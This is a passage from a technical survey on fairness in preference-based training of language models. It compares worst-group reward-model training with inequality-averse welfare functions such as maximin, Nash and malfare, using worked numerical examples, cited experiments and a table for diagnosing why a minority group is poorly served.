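| Method | Accuracy | Gap (points) | p-value for accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
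| Ordinary | 71.9% | 12.5 | – |
| Normalising by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 | 0.085 |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 | 0.054 |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 | 0.009 |

Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden preference for each user, raised average accuracy almost as much as P-GRPO did but nearly doubled the gap. P-GRPO narrowed the gap by about one point, but the p-values don't show whether that change is reliable. In a test with four candidate films, Wang and colleagues report 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for the ordinary method, a smaller gain than in the table.

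Random cluster labels removed the improvement, so the method depends on clusters that reflect real differences in taste. Wang and colleagues also assume that these clusters stay stable. They warn that personalisation can reduce users' exposure to other perspectives, and that consistent answers may be better for factual information and safety.

### Groups that want the same thing

If all groups place the same value on any given response, all the welfare functions considered here choose the same response. Conflict between groups then adds nothing to any group's shortfall, and any remaining shortfall comes from errors.

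When groups that share a standard also ask the same prompts and share a policy, their outcomes are equal however bad the predictions are, because each answer is as good or bad for one group as for the other. Unequal outcomes arise when the groups ask different prompts, for instance because one group writes in another dialect. A reward model that ranks responses to those prompts badly then harms only that group.

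Equal accuracy still does not guarantee equal outcomes in this case. Suppose each group has its own prompt with three responses worth 1, 0.6 and 0. The reward model misorders one of the three pairs for each group, so its ranking accuracy is 67% for both. If it swaps the two worst responses for the majority and the two best for the minority, the policy still gives the majority its best response, worth 1, but gives the minority the one worth 0.6. Without a KL penalty, perfect ranking would give both groups 1 even if the reward model misjudged the size of the differences, because the policy never has to weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

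A developer can partly check whether groups agree by asking members of each to compare the same pairs of responses. If most members of both groups choose the same response in nearly every pair, conflict between their preferences is unlikely to explain a large difference in outcomes. The majorities can differ in size, since a group that chooses less consistently will have majorities closer to 50%.

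### When the prediction is the benefit

In speech recognition, the system's prediction is the transcript users want, so errors in the prediction directly make the service worse. If the system gets 10% of one group's words wrong and 30% of another's, the second group is served less well. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives the example of facial recognition, where unequal accuracy limits access to a system and, when police use the technology, leads to unequal rates of false arrest. This is why research on fair classifiers often treats a group's loss as the harm it suffers.

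If a group's utility is 1 minus its loss, the two kinds of fairness have the same solution:

max over h of (min over g of (1 − L_g(h))) = 1 − min over h of (max over g of L_g(h))

If group g's utility is c − k · L_g, where L_g is the group's loss, k is positive, and both constants are the same for every group, then the group with the highest loss also has the lowest utility. Worst-group training is therefore maximin, and minimising the share-weighted average loss is the utilitarian rule. If c is instead each group's unavoidable loss and k is 1, maximin becomes the regret rule, which minimises the largest excess loss.

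Some language-model tests come close to the case where equal accuracy delivers equal outcomes. The MovieLens test rewarded the policy for naming the right film, and the GlobalOpinionQA survey tests measured how well a model predicted a population's opinions. Someone who wants a recommendation or an estimate of public opinion benefits directly from accuracy. In ordinary preference training, by contrast, users see the policy's answers, not the reward model's predictions.

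A classifier's errors can help some people and harm others. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) define a person's benefit by how far the prediction exceeds or falls short of the true label. For yes-or-no decisions, they assign a benefit of 1 to a correct decision, 0 to a wrongful refusal and 1.5 to a wrongful approval. Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of each of two groups. If all the errors in the first group are wrongful refusals and all those in the second are wrongful approvals, the average benefit is 0.8 in the first group and 1.1 in the second.

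Heidari and colleagues minimise prediction loss while requiring a minimum level of welfare, which they measure across individuals using alpha-fairness with alpha between 0 and 1. One of their examples compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model ranks higher on a measure of equality, but the second ranks higher on their welfare measure because four people gain and one loses only slightly. Under strict maximin, the first would rank higher because its lowest benefit is 0.8 rather than 0.78.

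Accuracy and welfare conflict in their framework because giving everyone the favourable decision maximises benefit. Higher welfare floors and stronger inequality aversion both reduced accuracy in their experiments. The floors also narrowed racial differences in error rates on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. In a regression test on crime data, the model met high floors mainly by raising everyone's prediction, which did not remove the difference between groups' average predictions.

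Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that parity constraints on a classifier can harm every group. They define a group's utility as the share of its members who receive a favourable decision, and study linear classifiers with a limit on how strongly scores can vary with group membership. Where the limit affects the result, it can be tightened in a way that helps neither group, and in some cases tightening it leaves both worse off. For example, if approval rates fell from 60% and 40% to 45% and 35%, the gap would halve but both groups would lose approvals. Their measure counts every approval as a benefit, including a loan the borrower cannot repay.

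### Averaging losses and averaging utilities

The equivalence between loss and utility holds at the utilitarian and maximin ends but not in general between them. Cousins uses the word "malfare" for a measure of overall harm and derives it from axioms that mirror the usual ones for welfare:

M_p = (Σ w_g · L_g^p)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1

At p = 1 this is the average loss, and as p grows it approaches the largest group loss. Cousins shows that intermediate values of p do not correspond to intermediate values of α when utility is defined as 1 minus loss.

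Suppose two equally large groups use a classifier. Model X has error rates of 0% and 50%, and model Y has an error rate of 30% for both. At p = 2, X's malfare is 0.354 and Y's is 0.300, so Y is better by this measure. But X scores higher on the Nash function applied to the shares of correct decisions, with √(1 × 0.5) = 0.707 against √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.700 for Y.

The measures disagree because they weight small improvements differently. Malfare at p = 2 weights each group in proportion to its error rate. If the rates are 1% and 2%, a small reduction in the second group's error rate counts twice as much as an equal reduction in the first's. Under the Nash function it counts only 1% more, because the groups' accuracies, 99% and 98%, are almost the same. If the error rates are 50% and 98%, malfare gives the second group about twice the weight of the first, while the Nash function gives it 25 times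 the weight. No single α matches p = 2 in both cases, since the first requires an α of about 68 and the second about 0.2.

The problem is worse for the log-loss used to train reward models. Log-loss has no upper limit, so 1 minus the loss can be negative, and the Nash function is undefined for negative utilities. Cousins notes that, in general, such losses can't be converted into non-negative utilities without changing which model is best. PAFO's Pareto criterion avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each group's loss went up or down.

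Malfare is also easier to estimate from limited data. For any p of at least 1, the estimate is never off by more than the largest error in any group's loss. The Nash function can be off by more than the largest error in any group's utility when a utility is near zero. For example, if two equally large groups have utilities of 1 and 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.1. If a small sample puts the second utility at 0, the estimated mean is 0, so an error of 0.01 in one group's utility changes the measured welfare by 0.1.

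## Using one remedy, the other or both

When groups with different tastes share a policy, a developer may need worst-group training to correct the reward model's errors about what the minority wants, an inequality-averse welfare function to give the minority more weight, or both.

### Four combinations in the running example

Suppose that ordinary training scores response C at 0.2 for the minority and that worst-group training corrects the score to its true value, 0.6. Every other score is exact, and each group has its own scores. The developer then chooses a policy by the utilitarian or the maximin rule. These are the groups' true utilities:

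| Reward-model training | Welfare function | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Worst-group | Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary | Maximin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group | Maximin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Better prediction alone doesn't change the policy, because A has a higher average than C with either score. Maximin alone mixes A and B, which raises the minority's utility from 0 to 0.5. It doesn't choose C because the uncorrected score wrongly shows C giving the minority less than 0.5. With both remedies, the policy always gives C. The corrected score then helps the majority as well, and maximin lowers average utility by 0.20 instead of 0.30.

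The example is built so that worst-group training finds the mistake. In practice it might not, because the wrong score barely raises the minority's log-loss, and training could instead put more weight on a third group whose choices are noisier.

Under the Nash function, the reward model with the wrong score leads to 80% A and 20% B, which gives the majority a utility of 0.80 and the minority 0.20. With the correct score, the minority gets 0.30 and the majority still gets 0.80.

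Better prediction can change the utilitarian choice when the groups are closer in size. If the minority makes up 45% of users, A's average is 0.55 and C's is 0.60, but the uncorrected score lowers C's predicted average to 0.42. The utilitarian rule therefore chooses A after ordinary training and C after worst-group training, which raises the minority's utility from 0 to 0.6. Maximin with the uncorrected score would give both groups only 0.5. With the corrected score, maximin and the utilitarian rule both choose C.

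### Experiments that vary one step at a time

No published experiment appears to run all four combinations on the same groups of annotators. Ramesh and colleagues varied the training loss, and Srewa and colleagues varied the aggregation rule. Comparisons between MaxMin-RLHF and pooled RLHF change both steps together.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a worst-case version of both steps. The method fits the reward model to the least favourable distribution within a distance ρ of the training data, then trains the policy on the least favourable distribution of prompts within the same distance. Neither step uses named groups. If the distance is the KL divergence, covering a minority that supplies 20% of the data could require a ρ as large as log 5, or about 1.6. The policy step also uses a single reward for each response, so it cannot weigh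 the interests of two groups that want different answers to the same prompt.

Wojtowicz and colleagues varied only the aggregation rule and found that pooled RLHF and the utilitarian rule both harmed some annotators. They also proved that pooled RLHF has the same expected effect on welfare as letting a randomly drawn annotator answer each prompt, if training and deployment use the same mix of prompts. People mostly disagreed about which option was better in the language-model and trolley-problem data, but about how much the choice mattered in the data on kidney allocation and food donations.

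The closest thing to a two-by-two experiment comes from robotics. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots for scripted users who preferred different speeds, heights or levels of energy use. They varied the quality of the preference labels and the method of training the policy. Averaging their four tasks with 100 users gives these satisfaction scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

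| Policy training | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| A separate run for each user | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CurriPO | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Changing the training method raised satisfaction by about 0.12 with either kind of label, while cleaner labels raised it by about 0.03. But every reward model had to predict at least 90% of held-out choices correctly, so the comparison of labels probably understates how much poor predictions can reduce satisfaction. Each user also received a personal policy, so nobody had to compromise with other users.

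The failures came from optimisation. For a user who wanted the robot to run at a speed of 5, ordinary training reached a satisfaction of only 0.001, even with 3.2 million steps instead of the usual 1.2 million. CurriPO starts from policies trained for other users, because a robot that already runs at a moderate speed can learn to run fast more easily than one that cannot run. At each stage, it picks the worst-served user among those whom some saved policy already serves tolerably, and continues training from the policy that suits that user best. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest.

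### Diagnosing a dissatisfied group

A developer cannot directly calculate how much of a group's shortfall comes from conflict and how much from error, because that requires the true utilities. Four measurements for each group help to separate the two: the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration, the group's utility under the deployed policy, and the group's utility under a policy trained for that group alone.

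Calibration means that when the reward model predicts a 70% chance of a choice, members make that choice about 70% of the time. Checking it can reveal errors that accuracy misses. In the running example, the minority's reward model predicts 66% of choices correctly whether it scores C at 0.2 or 0.6, because both scores imply the same winner in every pair. The average predicted probability of the winner is also 66% in both cases, so the error appears only when the developer checks each pair separately. With the wrong score of 0.2, the model predicts that minority members choose C over A 55% of the time and B over C 69% of the time, but the true rates are 65% and 60%. With about 100 comparisons between C and A, the observed rate would be two standard errors from the prediction.

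Held-out comparisons are enough to measure accuracy and calibration if they come from members of the group and include responses from the current policy. Measuring the two utilities requires new judgements from the group. Scores from the reward model used in training cannot replace these judgements, because training favours responses that the model overrates. Members can rate responses from several policies without knowing which policy produced each one.

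Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one simple comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but that two per person can under mild conditions. Indifferent people's answers to two comparisons that raise the same issue will agree about half the time, whereas people with strong views will nearly always answer consistently. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

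The measurements suggest different remedies:

| Predictions for the group | Outcome for the group | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and calibrated | Far below its own best policy | Conflict with other groups | A more inequality-averse welfare function or a group-conditioned policy |
| Accurate but poorly calibrated | Far below its own best policy | Wrong sizes of reward differences, perhaps with conflict | More comparisons involving compromise responses |
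| Inaccurate | Far below its own best policy | Error, perhaps with conflict | More labels from the group or worst-group training |
| Inaccurate | Close to its own best policy | Mistakes about responses the policy rarely gives | Another check when the policy changes |
| Accurate and calibrated | Poor even under a policy trained for it alone | Failed optimisation or too strong a KL penalty | A different starting policy or a weaker penalty |

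A policy trained for one group is only an estimate of the best policy for that group. For Kim and Choi's fast-running user, the personal policy was useless, so a comparison with it would have shown almost no shortfall. The developer should therefore also ask each group to judge policies trained for other groups, and use the policy that group likes best as its benchmark.

If both conflict and error seem likely, the developer can refit the reward models with the fresh judgements, train a new policy under the same welfare function, and ask the group to judge it. The improvement is an estimate of how much of the shortfall was due to error, and the remaining shortfall is an estimate of how much is due to conflict. Under maximin in the running example, the minority would move from 0.5 to 0.6, so the estimates would be 0.1 for error and 0.4 for conflict.

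Choosing a policy to limit these shortfalls cannot harm the worst-off group much if the largest remaining shortfall is small. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) proves a result of this kind for regression models, and the same argument works for policies. If a policy leaves no group more than 0.2 below its own best, its worst-off group is at most 0.2 below the maximin value.

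### What a developer owes each group

A diagnosis can show that a minority loses because of conflict, but whether the developer should do anything about it is a moral question. No policy can satisfy every idea of equity at once. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) gives the example of a treatment that works better for some groups than for others. Treating every group at the same rate then produces unequal health, so a policy cannot equalize both treatment rates and health.

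A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by building separate systems. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare this to a dinner party that splits between two restaurants. They also warn that splitting can divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for everyone, and that several systems with different goals may conflict.

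**Accurate understanding, with the trade-off left to a vote or an average.** On this view, a developer owes each group an accurate understanding of what that group wants, and a collective decision can settle the trade-off between groups. Conitzer and colleagues describe a procedure that could work this way. A model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate a response, and an explicit rule combines the predicted ratings for a sample that represents everyone affected. Unlike pooled training, this lets people see and dispute the rule. Conitzer and colleagues expect the result to be fairer and more widely accepted. They leave the choice of rule open and do not claim that accurate understanding is all a developer owes a group.

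The main objection to this view is that a reward model can predict a group's preferences perfectly and the group can still get nothing. In the running example, a majority vote selects A. Under this view, the outcome is fair after worst-group training and unfair after ordinary training, although every user gets the same answers in both cases. Voting is also not a single neutral procedure. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner.

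A lottery gives the minority some influence. In a lottery that Wojtowicz and colleagues call a random dictatorship, the policy gives a randomly chosen person's favourite response, so nobody benefits from misreporting their preferences. In the running example, it gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the majority's utility is 0.80 and the minority's is 0.20. The Nash policy also gives the majority 0.80 but raises the minority's utility to 0.30, because it can use C, which is nobody's favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the attainable average welfare in the worst case, though the loss was limited in their four datasets.

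Results from voting theory also do not automatically carry over to RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* identifies differences between the two settings that prevent this. Halpern and colleagues' survey gives an example in which every annotator prefers one response to another. Any standard voting rule would rank the preferred response higher, but a linear reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons can rank it lower, because the same few parameters also have to fit all the other pairs.

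**A guaranteed level of satisfaction.** People have to live with a policy's answers, however accurate the predictions behind them. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging algorithms by their consequences. It simulates a programme that offers a public defender's clients rides to court, spending money where each dollar would raise attendance most. With a budget of $80,000, the programme would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse. Making predictions equally accurate for both groups would not remove that difference. The paper proposes asking stakeholders how much attendance and equal spending matter to them, then searching for the policy that best meets those preferences.

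A welfare floor is one way to implement a guarantee. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it amounts to maximising a weighted average, with extra weight only for those who would otherwise fall below the floor. To guarantee the minority 0.3 in the running example, the developer has to raise the minority's weight from 0.20 to 0.53 and keep the majority's at 0.80. The policy then gives A half the time and C the other half.

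Someone must still decide how high the floor should be and whom it protects. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever decides, although pooled RLHF already gives similar power to whoever selects the annotators. Manski worries that researchers often assume welfare functions far from what the population values. He also points out that equality between groups is compatible with any amount of inequality within them. A guarantee that ignores group size can also let a very small group dictate the policy.

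The utilitarian rule maximizes total welfare without either fairness guarantee. It counts everyone equally, and Harsanyi's theorem supports it. Conitzer and colleagues describe anonymity as a standard democratic principle, though they leave open whether it should apply to AI. Anonymity requires that swapping two voters' ballots leave the result unchanged, so giving extra weight to members of a small group violates it. Shirali and colleagues regard average reward as the natural choice among the goals that pairwise preferences can define, but they advise against using trained policies to represent a population's aggregate preferences, even where averaging is appropriate.

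The main objection to averaging is that a gain for one person does not compensate another for a loss. Averaging also gives evaluators a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators rate a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third evaluator reports 3, the average is 5, but reporting 0 lowers it to 4. The median is 6 in both cases, but it does not reflect how strongly the third evaluator objects.

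Manski argues that a utilitarian can take equity into account if people care about it. If each majority member valued A at less than 0.75 because it leaves the minority with nothing, C would have the higher average. A developer who asks people only which answer suits them best would not learn that they care about equity, so the developer also has to ask what they think other users should get.
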